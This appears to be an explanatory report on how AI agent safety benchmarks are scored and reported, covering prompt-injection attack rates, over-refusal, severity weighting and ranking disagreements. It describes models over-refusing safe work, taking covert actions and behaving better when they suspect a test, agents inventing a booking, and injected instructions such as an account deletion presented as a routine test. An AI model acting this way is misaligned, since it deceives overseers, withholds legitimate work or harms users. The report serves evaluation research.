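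An incapable agent can't improve its result on a measure that requires both safety and success. Across models, task sets and institutes, 15% to 58% of runs were both fully safe and fully correct, while the corresponding safety percentages ranged from 80% to 100%.

#### "Security by incompetence"

A lack of capability can also protect an agent from attackers. *WASP*, a benchmark by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, tests web agents with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent will read. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes the benchmark's two attack success rates. The intermediate rate counts attacks that divert the agent from the user's task at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts only those in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

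Attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The rate of completed attacks is the better measure of the harm these agents would do as they are, while the rate of partial success indicates the risk from a more capable agent that obeys injected instructions just as readily.

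Limits set by the tester can also make an agent incompetent. *Heads of Security* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, stops any run that exceeds a length limit and scores both the user's task and the attacker's task as failed. An agent that exceeds the limit therefore counts as having resisted the attack. The researchers removed tasks that could exceed the limit from one of their benchmarks but not from another, AgentDyn. On AgentDyn, a defence that only made the agent's runs longer could look effective to readers who didn't check how many of the user's tasks the agent completed.

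### Refusals and inaction

An agent that refuses every task has a violation rate of 0%. More generally, if an agent refuses a share q of its tasks at random and otherwise behaves as before, its new rate is

(1 − q) × old rate.

Agent A could meet the 1% limit by refusing 97.5% of its tasks. It would behave no better in the remaining tasks, and it would do almost no work for the organisation.

Unlike incapacity, refusal may be the right choice. An agent should refuse to help a fired employee get into the company's code, and stopping to ask is often the safest response to an ambiguous request. A cautious policy may also persist as the agent becomes more capable. Over-refusal means declining legitimate work that the agent could have done safely. It leaves that work undone and can indirectly increase risk if frustrated employees turn to a less careful agent.

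Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, distinguish inaction from safe conduct. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which an agent sets wages, manages investments or prices deliveries under pressure to break a rule. Each decision is classed as a violation, a compliant action or no action. The violation rate excludes cases with no action, and Ling and colleagues say a higher no-action rate indicates "greater abstention, not greater safety".

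GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate of the eight models, at 8.5%. But in 11 groups of cases, it took no action more than 20% of the time. The table shows how much it matters how inaction is counted in three of these groups.

| GLM-5's task | No action | Violation rate, inaction counted as safe | Inaction left out | Inaction counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a wage when the user asks for one below the legal minimum | 71% | 17% | 57% | 88% |
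| Design an offer with no request to hide fees | 77% | 8% | 36% | 85% |
| Advise a client with no request to omit warnings | 81% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The best way to score inaction depends on the request. In the first row, doing nothing may be what the agent should do, since the user is asking for something illegal. Leaving those cases out makes GLM-5 look worse than it was. In the other two rows, the agent had legitimate work to do, so crediting it for inaction would be too generous. Ling and colleagues don't publish each model's overall no-action rate, so readers can't tell how much of GLM-5's lead depends on the scoring rule.

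A model can also refuse an openly improper request yet break the same rule while working toward a goal. When the user asked for an investment above the limit on risky holdings, none of the eight models made it. Given only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the limit in 92% of its decisions and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. The minimum-wage cases showed the opposite pattern, with far more violations when the user asked for them. A test with only one kind of pressure would miss one of these problems.

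#### What the XSTest column in SABER measures

Before running their own benchmark, Hu and colleagues put 13 models through nine existing safety tests. Two models did very well on several of the tests.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.6% unsafe | 0.0% unsafe |
| AgentHarm, harmful jobs for agents | 0.0% unsafe | 1.1% unsafe |
| InjecAgent, prompt injection | 0.0% attack success | 0.0% attack success |
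| AgentDyn, prompt injection | 0.0% attack success | 0.0% attack success |
| XSTest, "safe-request compliance" | 32.2% | 53.6% |

Hu and colleagues conclude from the last row that part of the two models' safety comes from over-refusal. XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

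It isn't clear, however, what the percentages measure. The table's caption describes them as compliance with safe requests, while the appendix describes them as the rate of correct responses to all 450 prompts. The caption's description doesn't fit Opus 4.6's score of 32.2%, because no whole number out of the 250 safe requests gives that percentage. The appendix's description fits the arithmetic, since 145 out of 450 is 32.2%, but it would mean that Opus 4.6 did worse than a model that refused every prompt, which would score 44% by being right about the 200 unsafe ones. That is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.6's results on harmful requests.

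The figures make more sense as the share of all 450 prompts that each model answered. On that reading, a perfect model would answer only the 250 safe prompts and score 56%, so GPT-5.4's 53.6% would be close to ideal. Opus 4.6 would have answered 145 prompts and therefore refused at least 105 of the 250 safe ones, or 42%. The evidence of over-refusal would be strong for Opus 4.6 and weak for GPT-5.4. A separate score for the safe prompts would show how often each model over-refuses.

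SABER is stricter, because it leaves unnecessary refusals out of its main violation rate. In one task, the user wants an agent to clear a project's old files from a shared disk. One tool quarantines only that project's files, while a faster one deletes every project's files. An agent that refuses gets no credit, because it could have used the first tool. On tasks like these, where blanket refusal doesn't help, Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate of the 13 models, but it was still 54.7%.

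### Agents that recognise the test

A capable model may detect signs that a task is a test, such as a company that doesn't exist or a tempting file placed suspiciously close to its instructions. If it behaves better when it detects such signs, its score will make it look safer than it is in real use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against covert action before acting. Covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, such as hiding from the user that a rule was broken.

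| Model | Covert actions before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |

The tests covered more than 180 situations unlike those used in training, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. But after training, the models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers intervened on that reasoning, the models took covert actions less often if they were aware of a test and more often if they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being observed.

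A simple model explains why the size of the reduction doesn't settle the matter. Let r be the share of tests that an agent recognises, v₁ its violation rate in those tests, and v₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀.

Suppose training cuts agent A's measured rate from 40% to 12%. The last two columns give different explanations of the same result.

| | Before training | After, if only recognition changed | After, if only conduct changed |
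|---|---|---|---|
| Tests recognised | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Violation rate when recognised | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Violation rate when not recognised | 44% | 44% | 13% |
| Measured violation rate | 40% | 12% | 12% |

Both explanations give a relative reduction of 70%. In real work, where the agent would seldom suspect a test, it would break the rules in about 44% of dangerous tasks if the first explanation is correct and about 13% if the second is.

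The same model limits how much of the fall in o3's rate recognition could explain. Before training, o3's rate in the tests it didn't recognise was probably at least 13%, because recognising a test tends to lower the average. If that rate had stayed the same, o3 would have needed to recognise about 97% of the tests after training to reach 0.4%. Recognition therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, though it may explain part of it. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the times they mention it gives only a minimum for how often they recognise one.

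The problem has since kept Apollo Research from giving a formal assessment of a model. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo tested an early version of the model and found that it often mentioned being in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Recognizing a test doesn't always improve an agent's conduct. The Singapore and Korean institutes rarely saw such recognition, and only in a flight-booking task with a complicated website. After a card payment failed, one agent decided that the site was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it invented a reservation and added the flights to the user's calendar. Similar doubts about whether the setting was real may have led to some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's test. In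 such cases, a test may exaggerate the danger.

Testers can compare violation rates between runs in which an agent mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't, but this can mislead because the situations that look most artificial may also be the most tempting. It is more informative to change the agent's suspicion directly, for example by removing clues that it is being tested from a random half of the tasks and seeing whether the violation rate changes. Developers with access to the model's internals can also suppress some of its representations of being in a test. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Monitoring real use avoids the problem almost entirely, but it can only start once the agent has begun work that could do harm.

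### Scores fitted to known tests

Developers fix the failures that tests reveal. A fix makes the agent safer if it also works on similar failures, but it may work only on the ones in the test. Suppose 80 of 200 published attacks succeed against agent A, or 40%. The developer trains A's successor on those attacks, and only 8 of them still succeed, or 4%. The tester then writes 200 new attacks in the same way, and 76 succeed, or 38%, so almost all of the apparent improvement was limited to the published attacks.

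This comparison of old and new tasks is the basic check. With 200 tasks in each set, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test can detect heavy fitting to the old tasks but not a slight advantage on them. The new tasks must also be as hard as the old ones, which the tester can check by running an older agent, trained before either set existed, on both.

Choosing the version of a model that scores best on a public benchmark is also a form of fitting to that benchmark, even if the model was never trained on it. Keeping some tasks secret helps, as long as the developer doesn't see the scores on those tasks before each choice.

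Attackers make the problem worse because they don't have to use published attacks. Defences with low attack success rates against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. Fixed attacks also become less effective as models improve. *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that the fixed attacks in *WASP* no longer test defences adequately because newer models resist them. A score near zero on such a set shows that the agent resists those attacks, but it shows very little about how the agent would perform against a determined attacker.

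Results from adaptive tests are harder to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill and effort. If one agent faces an expert for a week and another faces an automated attacker for an hour, the difference in their rates may be due more to the attackers than to the agents. The tester should therefore give every agent the same attacker, the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of its defences. A fixed set of attacks is still useful for detecting when a new release resists old attacks less well.

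### Safetywashing

A safety score can also improve because the test largely measures general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named the resulting problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They proposed a way to detect it:

1. Collect the scores of many language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities.
2. Combine these into one capability score per model. The method, principal component analysis, chooses the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. One such score captured about three quarters of it.
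3. Calculate the correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on a safety test.

A high correlation between a safety test and a general ability test means that both rank models in much the same order. Ren and colleagues found this for several well-known safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. Tests of bias correlated much less with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because knowing less counted as safer.

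The choice of measure could matter as much as the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model is right more often, and it correlated closely with capability. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with capability much less. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus on properties they can separate from general capability, because ordinary development is likely to improve the others.

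Capability can also make an agent safer. An agent that understands what a script does is less likely to run a destructive one by accident. Hu and colleagues attribute 47.7% of the harmful runs in SABER to misunderstanding the task, more than to obeying injected instructions or complying with harmful operations. If better models misunderstand less, some of that harm should disappear without special safety training. An organisation that uses the agent benefits equally whether the agent's violations fell because of safety research or general progress.

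The correlation also can't show that capability caused the improvement. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if the test measured safety perfectly. With only a few models, one unusual model can change the result. Tang and colleagues report that ability at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.91) but weakly with choosing safely among relevant actions (0.24). Leaving out AutoGLM, the agent that rarely did anything relevant, raises the second correlation to about 0.71. The more capable of the remaining seven agents tended to choose more safely, but seven are too few to show whether this holds generally.

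Ren and colleagues' objection is therefore stronger against claims about research than against claims about an agent. If a developer credits a new safety method for a fall in violations from 40% to 34%, it needs to compare the new agent with one of similar ability trained without that method. If the developer claims only that the new agent breaks fewer rules, the claim can be true whatever the cause, but the cause still affects how far the result will carry over to other work. An agent with better understanding may break fewer rules by accident without being any less willing to break a rule that keeps it from its goal.

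## Rankings that change with the benchmark or the weighting

An agent that seldom breaks rules by accident may often break them to reach a goal, or the reverse. Most safety benchmarks concentrate on one kind of failure, so the best agent on one benchmark may not be the best on another. Rankings can also change within a single benchmark, depending on how much more a serious violation counts than a minor one.

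### Twelve models on four benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. A different team created BARC-Bench.

| Benchmark | Source of the danger | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | The user asks for something harmful | 50 |
| AgentDojo | Data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions | 250, in five simulated workspaces |
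| InjecAgent | Tool results contain an attacker's instructions | 50 |
| ODCV-Bench | The agent can reach a performance target more easily by breaking a rule | 78 to 80 |

They measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and the calculation adds up each model's ranks. With m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12 × S ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)],

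where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. (Ties need a small correction.) If four benchmarks put 11 models in the same order, the totals run from 4 to 44 and W is 1. If good ranks on one benchmark cancel bad ranks on another, every total is close to 24 and W is close to 0. Random rankings give an average W of 1 ÷ m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks.

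Li and colleagues found a Kendall's W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. The p-value was 0.94, so random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. They conclude that there is no evidence that the four benchmarks rank models consistently, a result one would expect if each measured an independent kind of safety.

The table shows the unsafe rates of four of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

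| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 74% (60–84) | 40% (34–46) | 2% (0–10) | 67% (56–76) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% (2–16) | 100% (98–100) | 0% (0–7) | 12% (6–20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% (2–16) | 100% (98–100) | 0% (0–7) | 45% (35–56) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% (88–94) | 42% (29–56) | 16% (10–26) |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks far safer than Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but far less safe on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick obeyed injected instructions in 42% of InjecAgent cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but Gemini broke rules almost three times as often as Llama to reach its targets. The intervals don't overlap in any of these comparisons, so sampling error probably doesn't explain either reversal.

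#### The AgentDojo scores may be upside down

The reversal between Grok and Claude may instead come from a scoring error, which would be more worrying. Li and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo attack rate as one minus a "security" score. If a high security score in their data meant that the attack had succeeded, the subtraction would have made the safest models look the least safe.

Other results make this plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have an attack rate of 100% on AgentDojo but 0% on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection. Hu and colleagues, who built SABER, recorded no successful injections against either model on two benchmarks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports AgentDojo success rates of 0% to 2.2% for single attempts with a fixed target against seven models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable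 Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

Li and colleagues argue instead that the 100% scores arise because the most capable agents follow every instruction, including the injected ones. They note that AgentDojo's workspaces mostly rank the models alike, but the workspaces would agree just as well if all their scores were inverted. Still, the comparison with other results doesn't prove a mistake, because the studies used different attacks and software.

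The possible mistake matters for the main finding. The rounded scores in the paper give a W of 0.15 to 0.19, depending on how one treats ties. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to between 0.45 and 0.56, which would be borderline to fairly strong evidence that the benchmarks agree. The strongest correlation between any two benchmarks, −0.53 for AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become positive. The ranking reversal between Llama and Gemini would remain, because it doesn't use AgentDojo.

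#### Why 11 models can't rule out agreement

Even if the AgentDojo scores are right, a W of 0.10 doesn't prove that the benchmarks are unrelated. With four benchmarks and 11 models, W must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks, so a study of this size would often miss modest agreement.

Agreement was even harder to find on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues used its stronger attacks because the ordinary ones hardly ever worked, but ten of the 11 models compared still scored zero. Grok came last because of one successful attack in 50. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a high attack success rate, was left out of the calculation of W because technical limits had stopped its AgentHarm run.

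The AgentHarm ranks are also unreliable near the top. The five safest models each behaved unsafely in two or three of their 50 cases, so one case could change their order. Chance differences like these can make rankings disagree even when the benchmarks measure the same thing. GPT-5.4, one of the two models tied for first, was also the judge.

### Always answering "unsafe"

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated this kind of check with more models. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using each benchmark's official code and scoring. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge. Only five models completed AgentDojo. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each record is unsafe.

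R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, giving it a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 (301 ÷ 571) and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

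A program that flags every record as unsafe would be useless for monitoring an agent because it would stop all legitimate work. F1 obscures this because correctly recognising harmless records doesn't directly raise the score. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on unsafe and harmless records, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Three benchmarks with three leaders

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows results for four of them, with ranks among the 18 in brackets. Higher scores are safer in every column.

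| Model | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm, safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 (1st) | 0.76 (12th) | 0.61 (8th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.59 (15th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 (17th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.79 (2nd) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.76 (5th) |

Each of the three benchmarks has a different leader, and no leader ranks in the top five on the other two. Nova-Lite never comes first but does well on all three. Wang and colleagues resampled the test items and found that the ranking within each benchmark hardly changed, so the choice of items probably doesn't explain the disagreement between benchmarks.

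Llama 3.1 8B may rank first partly because it lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe. The model also gave valid outputs in only 116 of 300 InjecAgent cases, and its score of 0.32 is based on those cases alone. Counting all the others as safe would raise the score to 0.74, while counting them all as successful attacks would lower it to 0.12.

#### A trade-off that disappeared

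Across 18 models, how well a model recognised harmless records in R-Judge had almost no correlation with how well it did on AgentHarm. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, was +0.02. An early set of seven models had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm.

Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of them. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would correlate this strongly about as often. The correlation across all 18 models is also uncertain, because it ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out. A study of a dozen models can show that particular models rank differently on two benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about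 how the benchmarks relate in general.

#### When benchmarks should agree

Wang and colleagues caution that disagreement doesn't invalidate any of these benchmarks. Recognising danger in a record, resisting an attacker and refusing a harmful request are different kinds of conduct, so there is no reason to expect one ranking for all of them. It is a mistake to use a score for one kind of conduct as a general safety score.

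Checking whether two benchmarks agree is fairer when they measure similar conduct. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by known tricks. After adjusting for the models' scores on two knowledge tests, they found a correlation of 0.72 among 19 models, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. They treat the result as evidence about harmful compliance only.

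Even within prompt injection tests, the model with the lowest attack success rate can change with the attacker's aim. In *On Task, Off Track*, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate on language tasks when the attacker wanted a harmful result, at 4.1%. When the attacker wanted an incorrect result, Claude's rate was 19.2%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest at 9.6%. A company worried about corrupted reports would choose a different model than a company worried about dangerous instructions.

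### Counting severity

Two agents can also swap ranks on the same tasks when the tester weights violations by the harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two file-managing agents that both complete 80% of their tasks but differ in how much harm their failures do. One misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other twice permanently deletes documents from a shared drive, and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

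Li and colleagues found that only two of the 40 benchmarks they catalogued weight violations by severity, and they recommend that future benchmarks do so.

Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to classify violations and give them weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If an agent commits several violations in a task, only the worst one counts. They then calculate two numbers:

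- Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation.
- The severity score is 1 minus the average weight over the tasks with a violation, so a higher score means milder violations.

The combined safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − severity score).

The first bracket is the violation rate and the second is the average severity, so their product is the expected harm per task on this scale. Subtracting this product from 1 gives a score that is higher for safer agents.

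The Princeton project's results page, *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, gives all three numbers for 13 agents that handled simulated airline customers. Five of those agents are shown below.

| Place | Compliance | Severity score | Result of the formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.968 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.970 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.961 | 0.96 |
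| 10 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| 13 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.758 | 0.76 |

The formula matches the published scores for all 13 agents, within rounding error. The scores are weaker evidence about the agents, because nearly half of the original 50 tasks contained errors.

#### Why the combined scores crowd near 1

The violation rates of these 13 agents range from 5% to 41%, a factor of about eight, but their combined scores range only from 0.76 to 0.97. Average severity is about 0.6 for most of these agents, so the amount subtracted from 1 is small even for an agent that broke a rule in two out of five tasks, which scores 0.76.

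The crowding also hides differences near the top. Of all 13 agents, the one in third place broke rules least often, but its violations were the most severe. Its score is within 0.01 of the second-place agent's, yet its expected harm per task was roughly a third higher (0.040 against 0.030). The exact gap in harm is uncertain because the figures are rounded.

If violations by A and B had an average severity of 0.5, A would score 0.80 and B 0.83. An agent with the same average severity that only just met the organisation's 1% limit would score 0.995. B's expected harm would be 34 times that agent's (0.17 against 0.005), but B's score would be only 17% lower. Publishing the expected harm would make the gap obvious.

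#### Rare disasters in an average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They treat safety as a separate constraint because, they argue, an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Their safety score has the same weakness, because it averages over severity. The agent in their example would score 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. An agent whose only violations were minor ones in 4% of tasks would also score 0.99, since 0.04 × 0.25 is 0.01. Under these weights, one violation of the highest severity counts the same as four minor ones, which is hard to defend if the severe violation destroys a customer database.

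### Two sets of weights for A and B

Suppose 6 of A's 80 violations and 8 of B's 68 are serious, and the rest are minor. The organisation can count a minor violation as 1 and choose a higher weight for a serious one.

| | Minor violations | Serious violations | Total if a serious one counts 4 | Total if a serious one counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 74 | 6 | 98 | 194 |
| Agent B | 60 | 8 | 92 | 220 |
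| Lower total | B | A | B | A |

Both weights are defensible. Four is the ratio between the highest and lowest weights that Rabanser and colleagues use. Twenty would suit an organisation that needs 15 minutes to repair a minor violation and five hours to repair a serious one. B is safer with a weight of 4 and A is safer with a weight of 20, although their conduct is the same in both cases. The order changes at a weight of 7, where the agents tie because 74 + 6 × 7 and 60 + 8 × 7 both equal 116.

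The difference between 6 and 8 serious violations could easily be due to chance, so the organisation would need a larger test before relying on it. A larger test would measure the two rates more precisely, but it couldn't determine how many minor violations are as bad as one serious one.

#### Dominance

One agent dominates another if it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. If B had committed 60 minor violations and 5 serious ones, it would have dominated A, and its weighted total would have been lower than A's with any positive weights. People who disagree about the weights could then agree that B did better on the test.

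When neither agent dominates the other, each is better on at least one measure. Someone who prefers one agent can favour it by giving most of the weight to a measure on which it does better. "Safer overall" has no definite meaning until someone states the weights.

GPT-5.4 dominates Gemini 3.1 Pro in the comparison by Li and colleagues. It was safer on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and tied on the other two benchmarks, so the result holds whether higher or lower AgentDojo scores are safer. The evidence comes almost entirely from ODCV-Bench (24% against 45%), because the AgentHarm difference is a single case.

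Checking for dominance can also narrow a long list. On the three measures used above, nine of the 18 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* are each dominated by at least one other model. A buyer who cares only about these measures can drop those nine without choosing any weights, but needs weights to choose among the remaining nine.

Whether one agent dominates another depends on which measures the tester includes. Each added measure may be one on which the dominated agent does better, so dominance becomes rarer as the list grows. A developer can also make its agent dominant by leaving out the one measure on which the agent does worse.

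### The case for a single score

If testers respond to these problems by publishing only separate measures, they leave the weighting to buyers, who have to choose an agent, and regulators, who have to approve or reject one. Anyone choosing between A and B has to judge, at least implicitly, whether two additional serious violations are worse than 14 additional minor ones. Stating a weight makes that judgement easier for others to check.

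A formula with stated weights lets critics object to a particular weight and recalculate the score. If the tester fixes the weights before seeing the results, a developer can't choose the ones that favour its own agent. A single score also helps a buyer who has 20 measures for each of 15 agents and no time to study them all.

This defence works only if the tester also publishes the separate measures, because otherwise nobody can try different weights. Developers also still have an incentive to prevent whichever violations are easiest to prevent. If a serious violation counts as four minor ones, a developer can improve its score more by preventing five misnamed folders than by preventing one permanent deletion. This is another reason to set a separate limit for serious violations.

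People often don't need to agree on exact weights. If one manager thinks a serious violation is 10 times as bad as a minor one and another thinks it is 50 times as bad, both should prefer A, because both ratios are above 7. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them chose a ratio below 7.

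## Reporting a test that no agent passes

Managers who disagree about how to weight serious violations still need to know that A and B both fail the 1% limit. They could easily miss this in a report that opens with "B is the safer agent", because many readers stop after the first few lines.

### The limit, the verdicts and the gap

The report should begin with the limit, the reasoning behind it and the date the organisation set it. The 1% limit comes from the $5,000 of damage the organisation will tolerate in a year, so a reader with the same workload who could tolerate $20,000 can work out an equivalent limit of 4%. The date matters because a tester who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that a favoured agent passes.

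The report then gives a verdict on every agent, including the best one. If it gives verdicts only on the worst agents, readers may assume that the best one passed. The possible verdicts are that the test shows the agent meets the limit, shows it exceeds the limit, or is inconclusive.

The report next gives the gap to the limit, with its interval. B's rate is 33 percentage points above the limit, with a 95% interval of 26 to 40 points, so bad luck in the choice of tasks can't explain its failure. An agent with four violations in 200 tasks would have a gap of 1 point and an interval from just below the limit to 4 points above it. Readers should treat these two agents very differently, even though neither has been shown to meet the limit.

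### Differences between agents

The comparison comes after the gap because readers can then see how much of the distance to the limit an improvement covers. The report should give both violation rates, the difference in points and the relative reduction. B's rate is 6 points lower than A's, with an interval of 1 to 11 points. The relative reduction is 15%, and it needs an interval too. For paired results, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

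√[(20 + 8) ÷ (80 × 68)] ≈ 0.072,

where 20 and 8 are the tasks in which only A or only B broke a rule. This gives an interval of about 2% to 26% for the relative reduction.

With more than two agents, the report should also show which ones the test can't tell apart. Suppose three agents attempt separate sets of 200 tasks and have violation rates of 34%, 40% and 46%. The test can distinguish the first from the third, but not the second from either. Statisticians often show this by giving the same letter to results that the test can't tell apart.

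| Violation rate | Group |
|---|---|
| 34% | a |
| 40% | a, b |
| 46% | b |

Agents that share a letter do not differ significantly. The report should include a note beside the table that this doesn't prove the agents are equally safe.

### Severity, finished work and refusals

The report next explains what produced the violation rates. Suppose the 200 tasks ended as follows for A and B, with the same numbers of serious violations as before.

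| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No violation, work done or rightly refused | 96 | 104 |
| No violation, unnecessary refusal | 9 | 13 |
| No violation, work unfinished for another reason | 15 | 15 |
| Minor violation | 74 | 60 |
| Serious violation | 6 | 8 |

B avoided violations in 12 more tasks than A. It acted correctly in eight more tasks and refused unnecessarily in four more. A reader who saw only the violation rates would count all 12 as improvements.

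Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, recommend reporting separately whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within the authority the user had granted, and whether it resisted an attacker's instructions. They object to scores based only on refusing and complying. Such scores rate two agents equally for tidying a folder, even if one used a tool limited to that folder and the other used a tool that can change the whole account. They also describe a model that rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark after training against prompt injection. When an attacker presented the deletion of a user's account as a routine test, the trained model carried it out in 78% of such attacks, although the untrained model had refused.

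Li and Zhao also argue that training can't make agents' actions safe at all. That claim is much harder to establish, but their reporting advice doesn't depend on it.

### What the test leaves out

The report should end with the limits of the test, in enough detail to prevent the most likely misreading. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said that the summary doesn't assess the model's alignment and wasn't meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. It also disclosed that the evaluation was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

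### The report on A and B, written twice

A short report on A and B that follows this order could read:

> Neither agent meets the 1% limit on rule violations that the organisation set before the test. The organisation based the limit on the $5,000 of damage it will tolerate a year, with an expected 1,000 dangerous tasks a year and $500 of damage per violation. In 200 tasks, A broke a rule in 80 (40%) and B in 68 (34%). A is 39 percentage points above the limit (95% interval 32 to 46) and B is 33 points above it (26 to 40). B's rate is 6 points lower than A's (1 to 11), a relative reduction of 15% (2% to 26%). B committed 8 serious violations and A 6, a difference that could be due to chance. B acted correctly in 104 tasks and A in 96. B refused 13 tasks unnecessarily and A 9. Each agent attempted each task once, in a sandbox, and no attacker adapted to either agent. The results do not estimate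 how often ordinary work goes wrong.

Someone who wanted to promote B could write this instead:

> B is the safest agent the organisation has tested. It committed 15% fewer violations than A, a statistically significant improvement, and its safety score is 10% higher. B broke no rules in nearly two thirds of a set of deliberately dangerous tasks. Switching from A to B would prevent about 60 violations a year and save about $30,000.

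Every figure in the second version is correct, but the version is misleading because it leaves out the limit. Readers learn that B would save $30,000 but not that it would still do about $170,000 of damage a year, 34 times what the organisation will tolerate. The version also omits the serious violations, the only kind that B committed more often. Adding "Neither agent meets the 1% limit" at the start would correct the worse of these omissions.

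### Checklists and official guidance

Li and colleagues compare agent safety benchmarks and propose eight items that future benchmarks should report. The short report on A and B covers only some of them.

| Item | Covered in the short report? |
|---|---|
| The threat model and how much authority the agent has | Partly, because it doesn't list the agents' tools and permissions |
| How realistic the test environment is | Partly, because it mentions only a sandbox |
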